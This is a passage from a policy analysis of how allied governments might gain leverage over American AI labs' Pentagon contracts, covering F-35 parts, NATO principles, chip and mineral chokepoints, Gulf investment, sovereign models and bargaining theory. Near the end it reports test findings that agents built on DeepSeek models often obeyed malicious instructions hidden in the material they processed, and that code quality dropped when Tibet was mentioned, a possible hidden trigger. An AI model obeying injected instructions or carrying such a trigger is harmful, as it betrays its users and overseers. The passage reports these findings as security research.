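The organizations soon returned to court because Dutch parts were still going to the United States, which supplies Israel. Their lawyer, Liesbeth Zegveld, said only Dutch companies made some of these parts (ABC News' *Dutch rights groups go back to court*). She asked for a penalty of €50,000 for each day the state failed to comply. On July 12, 2024, the court in The Hague refused her request. The February order covered only direct deliveries, and the appeal judges had not ruled on parts that travel through other countries, according to NL Times' *Dutch State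 didn't violate F-35 supply ban to Israel* (2024).

The state meanwhile appealed against the ban. Its lawyers doubted that the state had the power to intervene in an American-run supply system and said that Israel could easily find the parts elsewhere, according to TRT World. They also said the Americans would deliver the parts anyway, according to JNS, citing the Associated Press. On October 3, 2025, the Dutch Supreme Court ruled that the appeal judges should not have assessed the risk of war crimes themselves. It ordered the minister to reassess the license within six weeks, considering whether there was a clear risk of serious violations of humanitarian law, and left the ban in place until then (*Minister must perform reassessment of licence to export F-35 parts to Israel*, 2025).

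The ministers kept Israel excluded. In the Dutch government's *Wapenexportbeleid* (2025), a letter to parliament dated November 14, they reasoned that the October ceasefire in Gaza was too recent to judge and stressed that the order did not concern exports to other countries. They kept the exclusion again after a review in mid-May 2026, with another review due within six months, according to the Dutch government's *Verslag Raad Buitenlandse Zaken Handel van 22 mei 2026* (2026).

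Dutch parts have probably continued to reach Israel through the United States, though nobody outside the program can trace a particular one. In written answers published by the Tweede Kamer (2025), the lower house of parliament, ministers explained that years can pass between the export of a part and the delivery of the finished jet. No one knows at export which air force will get the part, so Dutch officials assess the country that receives it. When a member of parliament asked whether receiving countries should refrain from passing the parts on to Israel, the ministers answered no and said the order did not extend that far.

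Britain avoided this problem by exempting parts supplied to the shared F-35 program when it suspended some arms licenses for Israel in 2024. The High Court in London rejected a challenge to the exemption in June 2025.

The Dutch had advantages that no ally has over an AI lab. They were formal partners in the program, they made parts that nobody else made, and a court had ordered their government to act. Even so, they controlled only the direct route. An allied contribution to a military AI system, such as a batch of labeled images, would be harder to trace than a part with a serial number.

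### NATO's principles and the summits

NATO's members, including the United States, adopted an AI strategy in October 2021 with six principles for military use. The principles are that AI should be lawful, reliable and governable, that humans should remain responsible for it, that people should be able to understand and trace its workings, and that developers should reduce bias. These are political commitments, so no court can enforce them, and a member that ignores them in its own national program faces no penalty.

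According to the Estonian think tank International Centre for Defence and Security (2026), European governments assumed that American policy would stay within this consensus and that the AI-enabled weapons they bought from the United States would continue to comply with it. The think tank judges that the second Trump administration, driven by competition with China, has cast aside many of the concerns behind NATO's strategy and now treats speed as a goal, while Europeans first ask how to use AI safely and accountably.

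The clearest example is in Hegseth's January 2026 memorandum. In a passage quoted by Rosen, Hegseth writes that the Pentagon must accept that moving too slowly is a greater danger than "the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning the risks of using models that don't reliably do what people intend. NATO's principle of reliability calls for a military to test whether models are reliable before using them. The principle of lawfulness sounds more like the all-lawful-uses clause, but it refers to international as well as national law, and the Pentagon's contracts leave American officials to interpret both.

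The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) involve more countries but weaker commitments. At the first, in The Hague in February 2023, about 60 governments endorsed a call to action, and the United States launched its own declaration on responsible military use of AI, which dozens of countries later joined. About 60 governments also backed a "blueprint for action" in Seoul in September 2024. In A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the final text, and the United States did not. That text affirmed human responsibility for AI-enabled weapons and encouraged testing and risk assessment, but created no legal duties.

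A European minister who objects to a lab's contract can't cite the summits as an obligation, and Washington did not agree to the newest text, from A Coruña. The principles are more useful in European purchasing. A ministry buying an American targeting system could require records that let its officers trace each recommendation to its sources, and refuse delivery without them. That requirement would apply only to the version sold to Europe, so American forces could go on using one without such records.

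### When the Pentagon bans a model that allies use

NATO and Five Eyes partners that had built Anthropic's models into shared platforms were affected by an American contract dispute they had no part in. Rosen notes that even if they could lawfully keep using the models for a time, it was unclear who would pay to replace them and how soon Washington might require the replacement.

Hegseth's first order, which banned military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, was the most alarming. Until Judge Lin suspended it, Palantir could not be sure it was free to keep supplying Claude to the British Ministry of Defence.

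The exclusion that the D.C. Circuit upheld covers only the Pentagon's own work, so a purchase that Britain makes and pays for itself should fall outside it. A platform that an ally shares with the Pentagon is harder to classify. If American money pays for the software, the supplier has to remove Claude from the American side and will probably prefer to maintain one version for everyone. The ally would then have to accept whichever model the Pentagon had chosen or pay for a separate build. Neither statute gives an allied government a right to be heard before the Pentagon acts.

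This also affects the limits that a lab sets on military use. An ally that was content with Anthropic's ban on fully autonomous weapons could end up using a replacement model whose supplier had accepted all lawful uses. The British ministry could negotiate limits on British use with the new supplier, but it could not restore the limits on the American side of a shared system.

### From refusing a mission to changing a contract

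OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon has two parties, and no alliance agreement adds an allied government as a third. The closest thing allies have to a right is Article 4 of the NATO treaty, which lets any member call for consultations when it believes its security is under threat, but these consultations don't oblige anyone to change a contract.

An ally could still try to link base access to AI contracts. Spain might offer to reopen Rota if the Pentagon extended OpenAI's promise about domestic surveillance to Spaniards. The base agreement would give Spain no legal ground for that demand, so the Americans would treat it as ordinary pressure and could respond with tariffs or by moving their ships. Spain's refusal over Iran was credible partly because it followed from a legal position, which a demand about a software contract would lack.

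Conditions on data look more promising. Canada told the United States what it could not do with Canadian intelligence, but did not ask it to stop sinking boats. Britain could set similar conditions for AI, for example by requiring an analyst to read the original of any British report before it goes into a system that proposes targets. This condition would bind American agencies whichever lab supplied the model.

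Compliance with the condition would be hard to verify. Caveats are marked on documents, so software can filter documents by them. But once a model has summarized forty reports from several countries into one paragraph, an American officer may not know that a British report shaped it, and British officials would not see the paragraph. The condition would also cover only the intelligence Britain supplies, and American agencies collect a great deal themselves.

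Britain would have to consider retaliation too. It depends heavily on American intelligence, which Washington can withhold quickly, as it did when it suspended sharing with Ukraine for about a week in March 2025. A government also seeking access to restricted American models would have even more to lose. Ministers might accept that risk to stay out of killings they consider illegal, as they apparently did over the boats. They would be less likely to accept it for a rule about how American analysts use software, unless they came to see a particular use as unlawful in itself.

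## Chips, minerals, energy and money from abroad

Britain depends on American intelligence, so it would hesitate to put conditions on American analysts. American AI labs depend on foreign countries too. One Dutch company makes the machines that print the finest circuits on leading AI chips, and Taiwan makes most of those chips. China refines most of the rare-earth metals used in the magnets in hard drives, cooling fans and guided missiles. Gulf governments have invested billions of dollars in OpenAI and Anthropic.

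People who see leverage in these inputs argue that a supplier can make a stronger threat than a customer. If European firms stopped buying Claude, Anthropic could sell some of the freed computing capacity to others, but if Taiwan's chip factories stopped production, replacing them would take years at any price.

### Weaponized interdependence

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman's 2019 article "Weaponized Interdependence" is the best-known version of this idea. Money, data and components move between countries mostly through a few hubs, because new users join whichever network already has the most users. A government with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or cut others off from it, which they call the chokepoint effect.

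One of their main examples is SWIFT, the Belgian company that carries payment messages between banks. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US Treasury obtained SWIFT records to trace terrorist money. In 2012 American and European pressure led SWIFT to disconnect Iranian banks.

To use a hub as a chokepoint, a government needs the hub on its territory and laws and agencies that let it control the hub. The United States has usually had both, and its June 2026 order on Fable 5 was a chokepoint effect in this sense. *The Logistics of Hegemony* (2026), a preprint on chip supply chains, likewise treats the current struggle over semiconductors as an adaptation of American dominance. But under the theory other governments can have this power too, and several of the hubs that AI depends on are outside the United States.

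### Dutch machines and Asian chips

The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the smallest features on a chip. Taiwan's TSMC uses them to make Nvidia's AI processors. The Dutch government decides whether ASML may export the machines, and at American urging it has never let one go to China.

Washington also has leverage over ASML. The company builds its light sources in San Diego, and American export rules can cover foreign machines that contain American technology. If the Dutch withheld machines from American chipmakers, the United States could withhold the parts ASML needs to build its machines.

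An embargo on new machines would take effect slowly, because chipmakers would keep the machines they have and only later factories would go without. Withdrawing ASML's spare parts and service engineers would probably disrupt chipmaking within weeks or months. The chips already in the labs' data centers would keep running for years in both cases. Because the factories that make American chips are mostly in Taiwan, the Dutch would have to embargo Taiwan to hurt a lab in California. That would cost ASML a large part of its sales and leave European carmakers and phone buyers short of chips.

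Taiwan and South Korea could act faster. Nvidia's processors need high-bandwidth memory, which comes mainly from the Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung, so a Korean cutoff would delay new AI chips within months. But Taiwan relies on American weapons to deter a Chinese invasion, and South Korea hosts about 28,500 American troops. Neither is likely to risk that protection over the terms of OpenAI's contract.

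Even a successful embargo would affect the Pentagon last. The Defense Production Act, which Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic, also lets the government move military orders to the front of a supplier's queue. A lab short of chips would ration its chatbot users and business customers first. The threat of an embargo would still be large in the inequality, because C would include much of the lab's growth, but carrying it out would not by itself stop any military work.

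### China's controls on American defense firms

China refines roughly 90 percent of the world's rare earths and makes a similar share of the strongest permanent magnets. American debates tend to overlook such inputs. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* argues that focusing on chips, models and cloud computing makes the United States look stronger than it is, and that a fair comparison must also include critical inputs and devices.

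Beijing has used its position as a supplier directly against American defense companies. On October 10, 2024, it sanctioned Skydio, the largest American drone maker, which supplies the US military and had sold drones to Taiwan's fire service. Chinese officials visited Skydio's suppliers, including the maker of its batteries, and told them to stop dealing with the company. Within three weeks Skydio was rationing customers to one battery per drone, and it expected no new supplier until the following spring. The shortage hurt Skydio, but the company kept its military business and looked for batteries elsewhere.

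In December 2024 China banned exports of all dual-use goods to American military users or for military purposes. The same order stopped most sales to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which are used in radar, night-vision equipment and ammunition. On April 4, 2025, China began requiring licenses to export seven rare earths and the magnets made from them to any country. Its magnet exports in May were about three-quarters lower than a year earlier, and Ford shut a Chicago plant for a week. The Wall Street Journal reported in August that a maker of drone parts for the US military had delayed orders by up to two months.

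The rules that Beijing announced on October 9, 2025, are the closest any foreign government has come to penalizing military AI through the supply chain. A foreign company would have needed a Chinese license to export a product if Chinese rare earths made up 0.1 percent or more of its value. Officials would in principle have refused licenses for foreign military users, and would have decided case by case on exports for advanced chips and for research on AI with potential military uses. China meant to make foreign companies trace the materials themselves, whereas Dutch officials could not trace an F-35 part once it had left the country.

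The rules never took effect. Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on a truce on October 30, and China suspended the rules for a year. It also suspended its ban on exports of gallium, germanium and antimony but kept the ban on exports to military users. The Wall Street Journal reported in November that Beijing was designing a licensing system that would speed up civilian orders and still exclude companies with ties to the American military.

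In exchange, Washington suspended a rule it had issued weeks earlier, which had extended its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted Chinese companies. This is the best evidence for this view of leverage, because a foreign government used its control of an input to change an American security policy within a month. It worked partly because the shortages hit carmakers and other civilian firms, whose complaints Washington could not ignore.

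But China asked for relief from restrictions on its own companies. It has not offered to restore any American firm's supplies in return for leaving defense work, and such an offer would work only if the firm trusted China to keep it. None of the four labs is on the lists of American defense companies that China published in 2024 and 2025. The labs buy few minerals themselves, so Chinese restrictions on minerals would affect them through chipmakers and data center builders.

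Such controls also lose force over time. After China held back rare earths from Japan in 2010, Japan cut its dependence on Chinese supplies from about 90 percent to about 60 percent. In July 2025 the Pentagon bought a $400 million stake in MP Materials, which runs the main American rare-earth mine, and guaranteed the company a minimum price for its rare earths. But a new refinery takes years to build, so China can probably repeat the threat several times before it stops working.

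### Gulf money and Gulf power

Several foreign states own shares in the labs. MGX, an Abu Dhabi state fund chaired by the United Arab Emirates' national security adviser, invested in OpenAI in 2024 and became a partner in Stargate, OpenAI's data-center venture, the next year. A unit of Mubadala, another Abu Dhabi fund, bought about $500 million of Anthropic shares in 2024 from the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The stake was roughly 3 percent of Anthropic at the time, and later share issues have diluted it. Qatar's sovereign fund joined Anthropic's funding round in September 2025. Singapore's GIC and an American firm led Anthropic's $30 billion round in February 2026, and MGX was among the other main investors.

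These stakes give investors little or no say over the companies. The FTX shares had no voting rights. At OpenAI, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints the directors of the business, so no outside investor can replace them. At Anthropic, a trust whose members hold no financial stake can elect most of the board. In a July 2025 memo obtained by WIRED, Amodei told staff that he wanted Gulf money without governance rights. He conceded that the hope of further investment could still give such investors some soft power.

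American security rules also make it harder for foreign shareholders to influence a lab's defense work by voting. To hold a facility clearance, which Anthropic has, a company must show that no foreign owner has the power to affect its classified contracts. If a foreign state gained that power, the US government would require the company to exclude it from decisions about those contracts and could suspend the clearance if the company didn't. A Gulf fund could in theory end a lab's classified work by acquiring too much influence over the lab, but the government can block the purchase first.

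A state fund could instead sell its shares or refuse to invest again. Selling would hurt the labs only briefly, since other investors have been eager to buy. A refusal would matter more if capital became scarce, because the labs have committed to years of infrastructure spending. The Gulf states would lose a profitable investment and some goodwill in Washington. They also host American bases and buy American weapons, so they have little reason to object to the labs' military work.

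Data centers give a host country faster leverage, because it can cut off their electricity in minutes. In May 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt site in Abu Dhabi. But the labs need foreign sites less than the Gulf's building plans suggest. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters were in the United States in May 2025, though it warns that power grid limits, slow permits and local opposition are making it harder to build more there.

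Analysts disagree about how much the UAE gained from the deal. Chatham House says the UAE bargained from strength, using its capital and energy to win substantial concessions, including a place in the American data-center system. But it also notes that the UAE still depends on the United States, Nvidia and OpenAI to build the site. Anton Leicht, a Carnegie Endowment fellow who writes about AI strategy for middle powers, told 80,000 Hours in June 2026 that the Emiratis couldn't ask for much, because even getting American permission to import the chips was contentious. Switching off the power would idle the Emiratis' own investment and probably end those imports. War has also made the location riskier. Iranian drones damaged Amazon data centers in the UAE and Bahrain in March 2026.

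In March 2025, Ontario tried to use energy as leverage by putting a 25 percent surcharge on the electricity it sells to Michigan, Minnesota and New York. Trump threatened to double his tariff on Canadian steel and aluminum, and Ontario suspended the surcharge a day after imposing it.

### Europe's industrial data

European manufacturers hold records of how machines run, fail and wear out, which American labs would need to automate factories. The manufacturers have started to pool these records without the labs. Siemens and a group of machine builders agreed in September 2025 to share data for a model that Siemens is developing itself, according to ManufacturingTomorrow's *Siemens and Machine Builders Agree on Groundbreaking Data Alliance* (2025). Germany also opened an Industrial AI Cloud in Munich in February 2026 to reduce its reliance on American computing providers, according to DW's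 *Germany bets on industrial AI to rival US and China* (2026), though the cloud runs on Nvidia chips.

Withholding this data would be a slow way to put pressure on a lab over a Pentagon contract signed last year. The lab would lose a future market but suffer no immediate harm, because its current products don't rely on the data. Thousands of private companies control the data, and a government would have to forbid them to share it with American labs. Those companies would then have to do without the best models in their factories while competitors in Asia and America used them.

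### Pax Silica

The US government has been trying to bring these scattered inputs into a single alliance. On December 12, 2025, Helberg launched Pax Silica, a non-binding initiative to build supply chains for chips, AI infrastructure and critical minerals that don't depend on China. It has since grown to 25 participants, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Dissecting the “Pax” in Pax Silica and Manila’s Opportunity*. Spain's Elcano Royal Institute argues that the initiative creates a hierarchy within the American-led system.

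France objected to the EU joining the initiative, calling it an attempt to colonize Europe that clashed with the EU's push for technological independence. On March 27, 2026, member states failed to give the Commission a mandate to negotiate because France would have voted against it, as Agence Europe's *France requests more time to authorise European Commission* reported. French diplomats said that seven other countries shared their position and that Washington was refusing to negotiate the terms (Agence Europe).

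Two assurances changed the outcome. The Commission promised member states a role in steering Europe's participation, according to Agence Europe's *EU Member States set to authorise Commission*. France also received informal guarantees that the EU would not have to copy American export controls on chips, such as those on ASML's machines, according to *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears* (Reiners, 2026). The EU joined Pax Silica in Washington on June 23, along with Germany and the Netherlands (RANE's *Brussels Joins U.S.-Led Pax Silica Alliance*, 2026).

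Europe therefore kept control over its most valuable input but got nothing in return for its use. Roberto Viola, the Commission's most senior digital official, made guaranteed access to American chips and models his main request in Washington, and Reiners writes that he returned empty-handed. Eleven days before the signing, Lutnick had cut all Europeans off from Fable 5, and the order was still in force. If the EU could not get a promise of access in return for joining a project that Washington badly wanted it to join, it would have had little chance of getting a clause in a Pentagon contract.

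### Can Europe trade its factories for access?

Leicht thinks Europe can do better if it offers more. In *A Roadmap for AI Middle Powers* he argued that as AI makes intelligence cheap, whatever still limits its use becomes more valuable, such as building chip machines, running clinical trials and manufacturing medicines. He says a country should therefore strengthen the bottlenecks it already occupies, connect them to American models and demand secure access to those models in return. He does not want Europe to race the labs, and estimates that a competitive allied model would cost about $500 billion over four years.

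His most concrete proposal is to trade compute for access to models. A European country would have a gigawatt of data centers built within one to two years and offer it to a lab that is short of capacity. In return, the lab would promise in writing to release the same models there as in the United States, at the same time. Leicht prefers a deal with a company to one with Washington because he thinks Washington would reopen a deal over unrelated quarrels. He cites the technology agreement between Britain and the United States, which stalled in December 2025 when American negotiators brought food standards into the talks. A lab with billions of dollars invested in a country such as Norway would also lobby Washington against cutting that country off.

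Leicht also warned in *Forging a Pax Silica* that the plan could fail because the United States is trying to rebuild at home the same capacities it wants from its allies. If ASML helped move its technology to America, the Netherlands would give up its advantage.

Cristina Caffarra, a competition economist, rejects the plan altogether. In *‘Middle Power Leverage’ is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI* (2026), she argues that profits go to the side with more bargaining power, and that bargaining power depends on outside options. In her view, once a factory runs on one lab's model and one cloud company's servers, leaving becomes so expensive that the lab can raise its price or change its terms. A contract won't prevent this, she says, because circumstances change and enforcement fails over time. She cites European businesses that built on American app stores and search engines and then found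 that the platforms set the rules. Her earlier essay, *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding*, summarizes Leicht's answer that integration binds both partners so that neither can exploit the other.

A simple model shows where they disagree. In John Nash's bargaining theory, each side gets its fallback, which is what it could earn without a deal, plus half of what the deal adds. Suppose, using invented figures, that a German machine maker and a lab can earn 100 together. Without a deal, the machine maker could earn 40 using an open-weight model, and the lab could earn 20 elsewhere. The deal adds 40, so the machine maker gets 60 and the lab 40. After five years of integration, the machine maker can no longer switch without rebuilding its systems, and its fallback drops to 10. If the lab's fallback is still 20, the machine maker gets 45 and the lab 55. The machine maker keeps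 its 60 only if the lab's fallback has also dropped by 30.

Caffarra is probably right about a single factory, because a lab with thousands of customers can easily lose one. Leicht's argument is stronger for a data center, which a lab cannot move once it has paid for it. Caffarra also says that open-weight models have narrowed the gap with American ones, which would leave the factory with a good alternative if it made sure it could switch. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) similarly argues that middle powers can preserve a real choice together, even though none can match American or Chinese AI alone.

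Some writers want governments to threaten to withhold inputs as well as offer them. *The Future’s Not Set*, a blog post by guywj, describes Judith Dada's proposal in The Economist for a coalition that would combine ASML, Korean memory, Japanese chip equipment, Canadian and Norwegian energy and German industrial data. Any one of these would be a fragile threat alone, but together they might withstand American retaliation. The post concedes that Washington could split the coalition by targeting its members one by one. *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, goes further. It questions why allies should keep supplying chips to the United States if it denies them its models, and argues that they should be ready to turn to China. That threat would be frightening if it were credible, but it is hard to believe from Japan, South Korea and Taiwan,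 which have the most to fear from China.

For a government that wants to change a lab's defense work, integration raises C, because the lab has more at stake in Europe, but lowers p, because Europe would suffer more from a break. A data center helps more than a factory that depends on the lab, since it commits the lab's money without tying the host's industry to one model. But Leicht would use whatever leverage this creates to secure access, and Caffarra would rather have Europe build its own systems. A government that also asked for limits on Pentagon contracts would be asking the lab to quarrel with Washington, when the access deal depends on the lab's influence there.

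## Building models at home

Caffarra's advice that Europe should build its own systems rests on a view that many European politicians share, that a country gets a say in the American labs' work for the Pentagon only once it has a sovereign model. Such a model is one the country can run and update without permission from a foreign company or government. On this view, a country that cannot do without American models can complain, but the labs know it will keep buying whatever they answer.

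Supporters of this view point to the June 2026 order that cut foreigners off from Fable 5. *Pour une souveraineté technologique sélective* (2026), by Anu Bradford, the law professor who coined the term "Brussels effect", opens with that order. Most often, though, supporters cite an episode that began over a year earlier and harmed a court.

### The International Criminal Court and Microsoft

The International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague tries people accused of war crimes and other atrocities. The United States is not one of its 125 member countries. In November 2024, its judges issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and his former defense minister. On February 6, 2025, Trump imposed sanctions on the chief prosecutor, Karim Khan. Americans who provide services to a person under such sanctions risk heavy fines and up to twenty years in prison.

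In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had blocked Khan's email account and that he had moved to Proton, a Swiss provider. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, denied that the company had ended or suspended its services to the court, according to heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*. A spokesperson said Microsoft had been in contact with the court during the process that led to "the disconnection of its sanctioned official from Microsoft services". The report and the denial are compatible, because Khan lost his account while the court kept its own. The spokesperson's wording does not specify who disconnected him. A foreign official lost his email because of an order signed in Washington, but politicians who say that Microsoft switched off the court are wrong, at least about 2025.

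The court relied on American companies for much more than email. One of its officials estimated that they supported, directly or indirectly, over 90 percent of its work at the start of 2025, according to the Asser Institute's *[Explainer] US sanctions against the ICC* (2026). The prosecutors kept their evidence on a platform from Relativity, a Chicago company. Staff began making backup copies in case Microsoft had to stop serving the court.

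On October 31, 2025, the International Criminal Court confirmed that it would replace Microsoft Office with openDesk, an open-source package from a company that the German government owns. Osvaldo Zavala Giler, the court's registrar, accepted that the change would be "expensive, inefficient and inconvenient in the short term" (Brussels Signal (2025)). It was also slow, and in 2026 Benjamin Thorne, a law lecturer at the University of Reading, said the court was still working with Microsoft (Justice Info, *How sanctions can weaponize US tech against the ICC*). By late September the court had stopped using Microsoft's software and had paid staff months in advance in case sanctions disrupted its payroll, according to the Financial Times, cited in Nieuws.nl's *ICC bereidt zich voor op meer sancties VS, gestopt met Microsoft* (2026).

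Washington then sanctioned the International Criminal Court's president in August 2026 and the court itself on October 9. The sanctions on the court bar American companies from serving it and cut it off from the dollar. Companies have six months to wind down their business with it (Quell, 2026, *‘Piece by piece’: Trump administration vows to dismantle International Criminal Court*). A temporary Treasury license covers some telecommunications and office software, according to *October 9, 2026* (Mr. Sanctions, 2026), a post on a sanctions lawyer's blog. Eight allied governments, including Britain, Germany and Japan, objected in a joint statement.

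Because the court had already switched, its staff can still open their documents when the license expires. But a European supplier is only partial protection, because Washington can also sanction European technology companies for serving the court, as the Coalition for the International Criminal Court's *Open Letter to the European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen* (2026) warns. The Dutch cloud company ProcoliX reportedly turned down new contracts with the court in September because of that risk, though the report comes from *Америка бьет по Европе. ИТ-компании рвут связи с Международным уголовным судом* (2026), an article on the Russian trade site CNews that relays the state news agency TASS.

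The EU's blocking statute of 1996 forbids European companies to obey the American sanctions on its list. *The Clock Is Ticking* (Reboul 2026) urges the Commission to add the sanctions on the court before the American license runs out. The EU extended the statute to American sanctions on Iran in 2018, but the French oil company Total still left Iran because it needed American banks more than it feared Brussels. A European model maker with American customers, investors or chip suppliers could face the same choice if Washington sanctioned one of its clients.

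The Dutch government is testing a software environment to replace Microsoft's in its offices and expects a first release at the end of 2027 (Haslam (2026), in *US sanctions force The Netherlands off Microsoft*). That is a long wait for email and word processing, which are much easier to replace than a leading AI model.

### Mistral, Helsing and Cohere

When European politicians talk about an alternative to the American labs, they usually mean Mistral, a Paris company that three French researchers started in 2023. In December 2025 the French armed forces ministry signed a framework agreement that opened Mistral's models and software to every service, and to research bodies under the ministry such as the aerospace laboratory ONERA. The software runs on French infrastructure, so the Commerce Department could not switch it off with a letter as it did Fable 5.

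Mistral still needs American chips to improve its models. It trains them on Nvidia hardware, and the data centers it is building will use more of it. If Washington stopped the sale of new chips, the French army's current model would keep working but would fall further behind each year. Washington could plausibly ration chips to allies. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have capped sales to most countries, including EU members such as Poland, but Trump withdrew it that May before it took effect. American venture funds also own part of Mistral, and the company sells through Microsoft's cloud.

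Money is the other constraint. Mistral's largest share sale by the end of 2025 raised €1.7 billion, most of it from ASML. Five months after that sale, Anthropic raised $30 billion in one round. Some European critics also think a single French company is not enough to base a European policy on (Stanciuc, 2026, *Europe frets over American AI as the tech world descends on France*).

Helsing, a Munich company founded in 2021, makes weapons and the AI that guides them. It has sold thousands of attack drones for use in Ukraine, and in 2025 its software flew a Swedish Gripen fighter in test flights with a safety pilot. Its models recognize targets and steer aircraft, but they cannot summarize intelligence reports or write code, which is much of what Central Command gets from the American labs. A European army would need both kinds of model to replace what Americans now sell it. Helsing and Mistral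 agreed in February 2025 to develop models together for defense.

Canada's candidate for a national model maker is Cohere, a Toronto company that sells language models to businesses and governments. In December 2024 the Canadian government promised it up to C$240 million toward computing power, and Cohere spent the money on capacity at an Ontario data center run by CoreWeave, an American company. That same month, TechCrunch reported that Palantir, an American defense supplier, was providing Cohere's models to some of its own customers.

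### National models in Asia and the Gulf

South Korea has tested the independence of its model makers more strictly than any other country. In 2025 the government picked five teams to build national models and promised them data and scarce computing power. In January 2026 it dropped two. It dropped Naver, the country's largest search company, because part of Naver's model reused trained parameters from Qwen, the Chinese company Alibaba's model family. The three remaining teams still train on Nvidia chips, which the rules allowed.

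Other governments care less about the origin of the model they build on. AI Singapore, a state-backed program, built earlier versions of its model for Southeast Asian languages on American open-weight models and switched to Qwen in November 2025. K2 Think, which Abu Dhabi's AI university and the company G42 released two months earlier, was also built on Qwen and ran on chips from the American company Cerebras. India's Sarvam trained its models from scratch, but on Nvidia processors.

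Few of these projects serve an army as Mistral does. The UAE's state arms company, EDGE, agreed in November 2025 to a joint venture with the California drone maker Anduril. Getting military AI this way does not give a Gulf government an alternative to American suppliers.

### Chinese models on European servers

The best downloadable models come from Chinese companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot. A European ministry can run one on its own machines without sending anything to China, and no government can take it back. Some American companies also release downloadable models. OpenAI published the weights of two in August 2025, and the June order could not have recalled copies already running in Paris. This protection lasts only as long as the downloaded version is good enough, because the publisher can stop releasing new versions.

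The research group Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. That delay matters little to a ministry that wants letters drafted, but a lot to an army defending its networks against someone with the newest American model. European models have been further behind. When Mistral released its Large 3 model in December 2025, the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave it roughly half the score of the leading American model. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because Large 3 answered directly while the American model could reason at length first, but buyers have to choose between the same models.

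Average scores also miss weaknesses that matter to an army. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek's downloadable models on its own servers. It found that agents built on one of them were twelve times as likely as American ones to obey malicious instructions hidden in the material they were processing. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which wants the world to buy American AI, so its choice of tests deserves some suspicion. Two months later the security company CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek's R1 wrote code with severe security flaws 19 percent of the time in ordinary tests, and 27 percent when the request said that the customer was in Tibet. CrowdStrike thought this was probably an unintended result of training, but a European defense ministry couldn't easily prove that, or rule out a deliberate flaw triggered by some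 other word.

### Exit and voice

Supporters of sovereign models tend to treat two claims as one, that a country with its own model is safer and that the American labs will have to listen to it. The economist Albert Hirschman's 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* gives the standard account of how these differ. An unhappy customer can leave a company, which Hirschman called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice.

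Hirschman began by asking why Nigeria's railway did not improve even as it lost freight to trucks. One reason was that the government covered its losses. The other was that the shippers most likely to make trouble had switched first, so managers no longer heard from them. Their exit was good for them, but it took pressure off the railway.

There is fairly good evidence that a sovereign model protects its owner. The ICC switched office software and kept working, and a French general staff using Mistral does not have to worry about how the US Commerce Department treats foreign users. The International Centre for Defence and Security argues that European allies must be able to use advanced models in defense without the United States, particularly to coordinate attacks across land, sea, air and cyberspace. Bradford wants only selective independence because she considers complete technological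 sovereignty an illusion. They disagree over how much independence is realistic for Europe, but neither argument depends on changing the Pentagon's contracts.

### Would the labs listen?

Consider again the lab with $3 billion a year in foreign sales and a $100 million Pentagon contract, and suppose that Washington would make it pay $300 million for giving up the contract. If the foreign customers have no good alternative, the lab might put the chance of their leaving at 2 percent. The expected loss is then $60 million, and the lab ignores the threat. If a European model does the job nearly as well and the chance rises to 30 percent, the expected loss is $900 million and the lab should give up the contract.

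Suppose that customers who account for two-thirds of those sales leave permanently. Giving up the contract would not bring them back, so the lab would no longer take them into account. The remaining $1 billion, at the same 30 percent, makes a threat worth $300 million, which is less than the $400 million that yielding would cost. The alternative therefore gave these countries leverage only until those customers switched to it. These calculations also assume that Washington would respond mildly if the lab gave up the contract. With the $2 billion penalty that Anthropic described in court, the lab would have kept the contract even before those customers left.

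The customers who stay may also be the least likely to object to military work, since those who object most have the strongest reason to leave. A lab would be left with foreign buyers who mainly want the best model, and the Pentagon, like the Nigerian treasury, would still be paying.

Hirschman saw the boycott as a middle course between leaving and complaining, in which customers leave but promise to come back if the company changes. A group of governments could move their offices to Mistral for a year and offer to return once OpenAI extended its promise about surveillance to their citizens. But a government that has spent heavily on a home-grown model will have created opponents of returning, starting with the company it paid, and a lab would notice this. The offer is most believable from a government that rents its alternative, for instance by running a downloaded model on leased servers.

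Departures can also encourage those who remain to speak up. Hirschman revised his theory in 1993 after studying East Germany, where thousands of citizens fled in 1989 and helped prompt those who stayed to protest. European militaries may have similarly encouraged one another to drop Palantir, but that led to more exit and no visible voice.

American companies have responded to the fear of dependence. In November 2025, according to Bloomberg's *SAP to Keep Microsoft EU Cloud Running If Trump Orders Shutdown* (2025), the German software company SAP agreed with Microsoft to keep Microsoft's cloud services running for government clients in Germany if sanctions interrupted them. Two months earlier, OpenAI had announced that it would serve German public offices through the same SAP-run cloud. The prospect of customers leaving probably helped to produce these gains, but they concern only access.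 They cause the companies little political trouble in Washington, and they give a German ministry one less reason to leave or to ask what else OpenAI's models are used for.

Supporters of domestic models can fairly reply, as advocates of market pressure do, that no large foreign customer is known to have demanded more than access. Until one does, the labs' record of conceding only on access partly reflects what customers have asked for.

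### Home-grown models also go to war

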